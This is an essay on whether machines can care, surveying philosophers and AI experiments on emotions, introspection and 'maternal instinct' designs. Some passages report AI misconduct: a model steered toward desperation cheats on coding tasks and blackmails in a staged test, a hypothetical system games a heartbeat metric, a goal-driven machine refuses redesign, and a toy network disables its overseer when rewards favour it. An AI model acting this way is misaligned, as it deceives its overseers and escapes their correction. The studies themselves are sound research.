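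Language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of writing, now translate anecdotes like this one well. Either they have a self that can be embarrassed or, more plausibly, finding the right word doesn't require one. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) defends Haugeland by arguing that nothing can understand language unless it cares, so engineers couldn't build a system that understands and then add care to it. If so, a good translation doesn't prove that the system understood the story, but translation is also no longer a test of whether a machine cares.

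Haugeland said more about giving a damn in a 2006 interview (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*). His example was a scientist who minds whether her theory agrees with her observations. When they conflict, she tries to resolve the conflict, and if she keeps failing, she accepts that she may have to give the theory up. Someone who didn't mind such conflicts, he said, couldn't be a scientist. This is nearly the reverse of step 2, because a self-deceived scientist would explain the awkward observation away. Haugeland was also confident that computing machines can't take responsibility, because they can't decide for themselves whether to follow the rules they are given. That may be a good reason to deny that they care, but it doesn't depend on how well they judge the odds.

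In his essay "Machines of Caring Grace" (2024), the computer scientist Terry Winograd asks how to build systems that support *human* care, which is different from building systems that care. Rousse quotes this passage alongside Haugeland's remark in *Language, Technology, & Care* (2025), a talk at the Topos Institute. In a later talk, *What's up with AI* (2025), Winograd went through ten supposed differences between people and computers, such as consciousness, belief and desire, and then added care. He traced care to the uncertainty of human life. But being uncertain isn't irrational, and a fully rational machine would be uncertain about many things too.

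Rousse's talk lists embodiment and mortality among the dimensions of caring. *Care at the Edge of Automation* (Rousse, 2025) suggests that people care because they are fragile and depend on one another. A program that its owners can restore from a backup is not fragile in this way, regardless of how it reasons.

Two of Rousse's other claims are closer to the necessity claim. One is that caring can drive people to act against reason, but this is compatible with some people caring without doing so. The other is that nobody can properly look after what matters while trying to optimise and control it. Friendships, for instance, break down when people manage them as a series of transactions. If so, an instrumentally rational person who wanted to keep a friend would stop managing the friendship that way.

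### When the measure fails

The mathematician David Spivak gives the most specific account of what present machines lack. In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) says he has no theory of care yet, but he provisionally describes caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility even when this means revising one's goals and measurements. Suppose a computer looks after a patient and is instructed to count a detected heartbeat as success. It could succeed by installing a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would rush to the bedside on hearing about the device.

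The computer doesn't fail the patient by being too rational. If its goal is a detected heartbeat, the device achieves that goal, just as altering a counter satisfies a machine whose only goal is a high number. If its goal is the patient's survival, the device is useless, and the computer has good reason to treat the heartbeat signal as possibly misleading evidence. Suppose the signal makes it 90% confident that the patient is alive, and it then detects no breathing, which it considers 50 times as likely if the patient has died. The odds that the patient is alive fall from 9:1 to 9:50, a probability of about 15%, so it should call a doctor at once.

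Spivak bets that people will one day build machines that care. He imagines an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on. He thinks something would have to make the system *want* the servers to be all right, not just monitor them, so that their decay bothered it. The easiest way for it to stop being bothered should be to repair the server, not to ignore the warning. He doesn't know how to specify this and suspects it is the real difficulty.

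Self-deception, like that of the diabetic boy's father, is a way of ignoring the warning. Spivak thinks evolution made our feelings hard to override because organisms whose signals were wrong, or easy to silence, did not survive. He adds that care based on a false understanding of its object can't achieve its aim. His caring machine would therefore need feelings, or something like them, that were mostly accurate.

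### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. If a delivery robot breaks down halfway, its owner loses something, but it is hard to see what the robot loses. Man and Damasio propose machines with a process like *homeostasis*, by which living things keep their temperature and other conditions within the limits they need to survive. In animals with minds, they say, feelings express how well the body is doing and help guide behaviour. A machine that had to keep itself in working order might likewise gain its own motives and a way to evaluate its actions. They look to soft robotics for suitable bodies. One could imagine a robot whose skin registers a tear roughly as ours registers a cut.

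This is a proposed design, not a working machine, and it covers only part of caring. A robot that protected itself would not yet care about anyone else, whereas a parent may risk her life for her child. The Edge essay that discussed choosing between an apple and an orange contrasts sharks with dolphins, which can feel *for others* as well as themselves, and suggests that caring began in the brain systems that keep parents looking after their young. On this view, a caring machine would have to respond to someone else's condition as well as its own. Mistakes would not help it respond to either. For example, a robot whose skin exaggerated every scratch would spend much of its time on unnecessary repairs.

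According to the same essay, wanting is emotional, so a machine without feelings would never act, much like a depressed person who can't get out of bed. This is hard to reconcile with machines that already pursue goals.

### Pursuing goals without feelings

The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players, but it is neither happy when it wins nor sad when it loses. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Stockfish to argue that emotions are only one way to produce the behaviour they produce in people. People investigate odd things because they enjoy finding out. A machine could investigate them because it had calculated the *value of information*, which is how much it can expect to gain by learning something. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has a 1 in 100 chance of hiding something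 worth 300 units. Digging then has an expected benefit of 3 units, so the machine digs if the effort amounts to 1 unit and moves on if it amounts to 5. It can improve its estimates as it learns which oddities tend to be worth investigating.

A machine could do some of what fear makes people do without being frightened. If it watched a sick child at night, it might check the child's breathing every hour. Suppose each check takes effort worth 1 unit and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a problem, and catching one is worth 10,000 units. The expected benefit is 10 units, which is more than the effort, so the machine checks. A frightened mother would check too, for much the same reason.

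The supplement takes the same view of friendship and of duty to one's parents, and concludes that an AI system that did not already care about such things at least a little would not come to care about them. Its main example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The machine would refuse a redesign that let it be happy, because it would then make fewer cubes, just as the mother refused the pill that would have ended her love for her child.

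Whether this machine cares about its cubes depends on the theory of caring. Stockfish would hardly count as caring on Frankfurt's theory, since it has no attitude to its own aim. The cube-making machine comes closer, because it wants to go on wanting cubes and wouldn't give this up for any amount of happiness. But Frankfurt would also require that the machine be able to step back from this desire and accept it as its own. Rousse objects that a similar machine, Bostrom's paperclip-maker, is unaffected by the question of why its goal matters. This objection is weak on Frankfurt's theory, because he thinks love doesn't rest on reasons either.

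Helm would say that neither machine cares, because both have goals without emotions. When one of its plans fails, the cube-maker corrects its predictions and tries something else, but it isn't disappointed. It could become much worse at predicting and still not be disappointed.

If someone melted the cubes, the machine's score would fall, but this would be a loss *to the machine* only if things can be good or bad for it. Giving it a kinder goal, such as a child's recovery, would not settle whether they can. Man and Damasio's robot is an attempt to build a machine for which things can be good or bad.

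### Emotion concepts in language models

Present language models, unlike the machine in the argument, are not perfectly rational. They learn from human writing, including its mistakes. Winograd's slides cite an October 2025 analysis that found AI models 50 per cent more sycophantic than people. Sycophantic models flatter users and adjust their answers to users' opinions, which sometimes makes the answers less accurate. The necessity claim therefore doesn't rule out that these models care, but it doesn't imply that they do, because irrationality could be necessary for caring without being sufficient.

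A model's statements are poor evidence that it cares. Winograd mentions Grem, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. When a four-year-old told Grem that she loved it, it answered that it loved her too. A system trained on human conversation would probably give this answer whether or not it cared about her.

Researchers have therefore looked inside the models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model built by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories to find a typical pattern for each emotion. They then looked for these patterns in other situations. For example, the fear pattern was stronger when a user claimed to have taken a larger, more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

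When the researchers artificially added the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to resort to blackmail in a staged scenario. The patterns therefore influence the model's behavior rather than merely accompanying it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that the patterns come from training, which pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits and so may lead them to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

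Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything, as *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives three reasons for caution. A state can influence behaviour without anyone experiencing it. A model can represent the fear of a user or a fictional character without being afraid itself, as a novelist can when writing about a frightened child. The methods may also miss patterns that are spread out or change with the context. According to the same paper, better evidence would be states that follow the system's own history and that human writing about emotions doesn't fully explain.

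Helm's theory suggests a further test for caring. If the model cared about the user who took too many painkillers, its fear should turn to relief when the user turned out to be safe, and its concern should outlast a change of subject. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mainly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing at that moment. This is closer to Ginger's excitement during a chess game than to lasting concern.

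The painkiller result is also relevant to step 2. The fear pattern grew as the reported danger grew, as a fitting fear would. If this is the beginning of something like fear for another person, it did not exceed what the evidence supported.

### Whether models can report their own states

The blindness claim is about self-knowledge, and researchers have started to test whether language models have any. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best on the test, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and hardly ever reported one when he added nothing. In the successful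 cases it noticed something odd before it wrote any word connected with the concept, so it was not just inferring the injection from its own answer.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its reports therefore depend partly on its internal states, but it can also invent explanations, as people do.

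By contrast, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no sign that the 21 openly available models they tested had special access to themselves. They asked the models questions about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually assigned to words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to other models.

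An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) bears more closely on whether a machine could discover what it wants. They trained models to make choices about homes, loans and holidays according to randomly set preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The training used only examples of choices and never stated the preferences. The models could still describe them fairly accurately afterwards, and further training made them better at it. They didn't need a dream or an unfounded hope. But a preference for natural light is very different from a deep longing, and a longing that training had shaped less directly might be harder to report.

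None of these experiments can settle whether a model feels anything. A state might affect behaviour in every way that fear does without being felt, though philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. If caring requires *felt* emotions, a model with a complete pattern of functional emotions might still not care. Frankfurt's theory doesn't make caring depend on any particular feeling, so the more important question on his account is whether the model has a lasting commitment that it accepts as its own.

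### Value functions and maternal instincts

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared emotions to a *value function* in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece carelessly can learn from the mistake before the game ends. Sutskever had in mind a patient like Elliot, whose decisions became very bad after he lost his emotions. The comparison counts against step 2, because a value function is useful when its estimates are accurate. A player who felt confident in lost positions would keep repeating the moves that led to them. But a purely selfish agent needs a value function too, so although the comparison explains how emotions might help people choose, it doesn't explain why they care about each other.

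Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants to give AI systems "maternal instincts". He began proposing this publicly in August 2025, arguing that a mother is a rare example of a more capable being who lets a less capable one influence her. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really".

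Balogh's own attempt starts with the machine as the child. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which they need within two steps. The child network can bring it or keep earning rewards from its own task, which Balogh suggests thinking of as a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. A "mother" network stops harmful choices and teaches the child to grade each action from 0 to 1 by what it could lead to for the thirsty person. After the mother leaves, a veto blocks any action graded below 0.5. If every action is below 0.5, the child must take one with the highest grade.

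Balogh shows that a network trained only on its own reward is indifferent to the thirsty. When he reversed every label that marked an outcome as harmful, it learned exactly the same behaviour. Changing how well it learns in this way would therefore not make it care. Adding a penalty for harm doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If bringing water earns 3 units of thanks and the penalty is 100, the network still gains more by doing harm when the game is worth more than 103. No reward can outweigh the veto in this way. In a second simulated world, where the child prepares a reply before speaking, networks with protected grades completed 270 conversations without a harmful word. But these worlds are tiny, and Balogh specified them in advance and decided what counts as harm.

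When the child network can't predict what an action will lead to, the design has it act as if the worst will happen. This rule is better understood as precaution in Pettit's sense than as an exaggerated fear, because it limits what the network does without requiring it to believe that the worst is likely.

Balogh uses the word "care" for this disposition but tries to avoid treating the network as a person. By most accounts, the network doesn't care about anyone. It may still value the game far more than the thirsty person and bring the water only because the veto forces it to. Frankfurt's lover, in contrast, supports the constraint.

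The difference matters for another of Hinton's claims, that a caring system could switch off its own care but would not want to. The mother who refused the pill shows why this might be true. Balogh has no general result on whether the child network would choose to keep its veto, but he did test whether it would switch off the mother while she was still raising it. It did so when the reward from being thanked for bringing water was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. If it had cared about the thirsty people for their own sake, it would have had a reason to keep her that did not depend on thanks.
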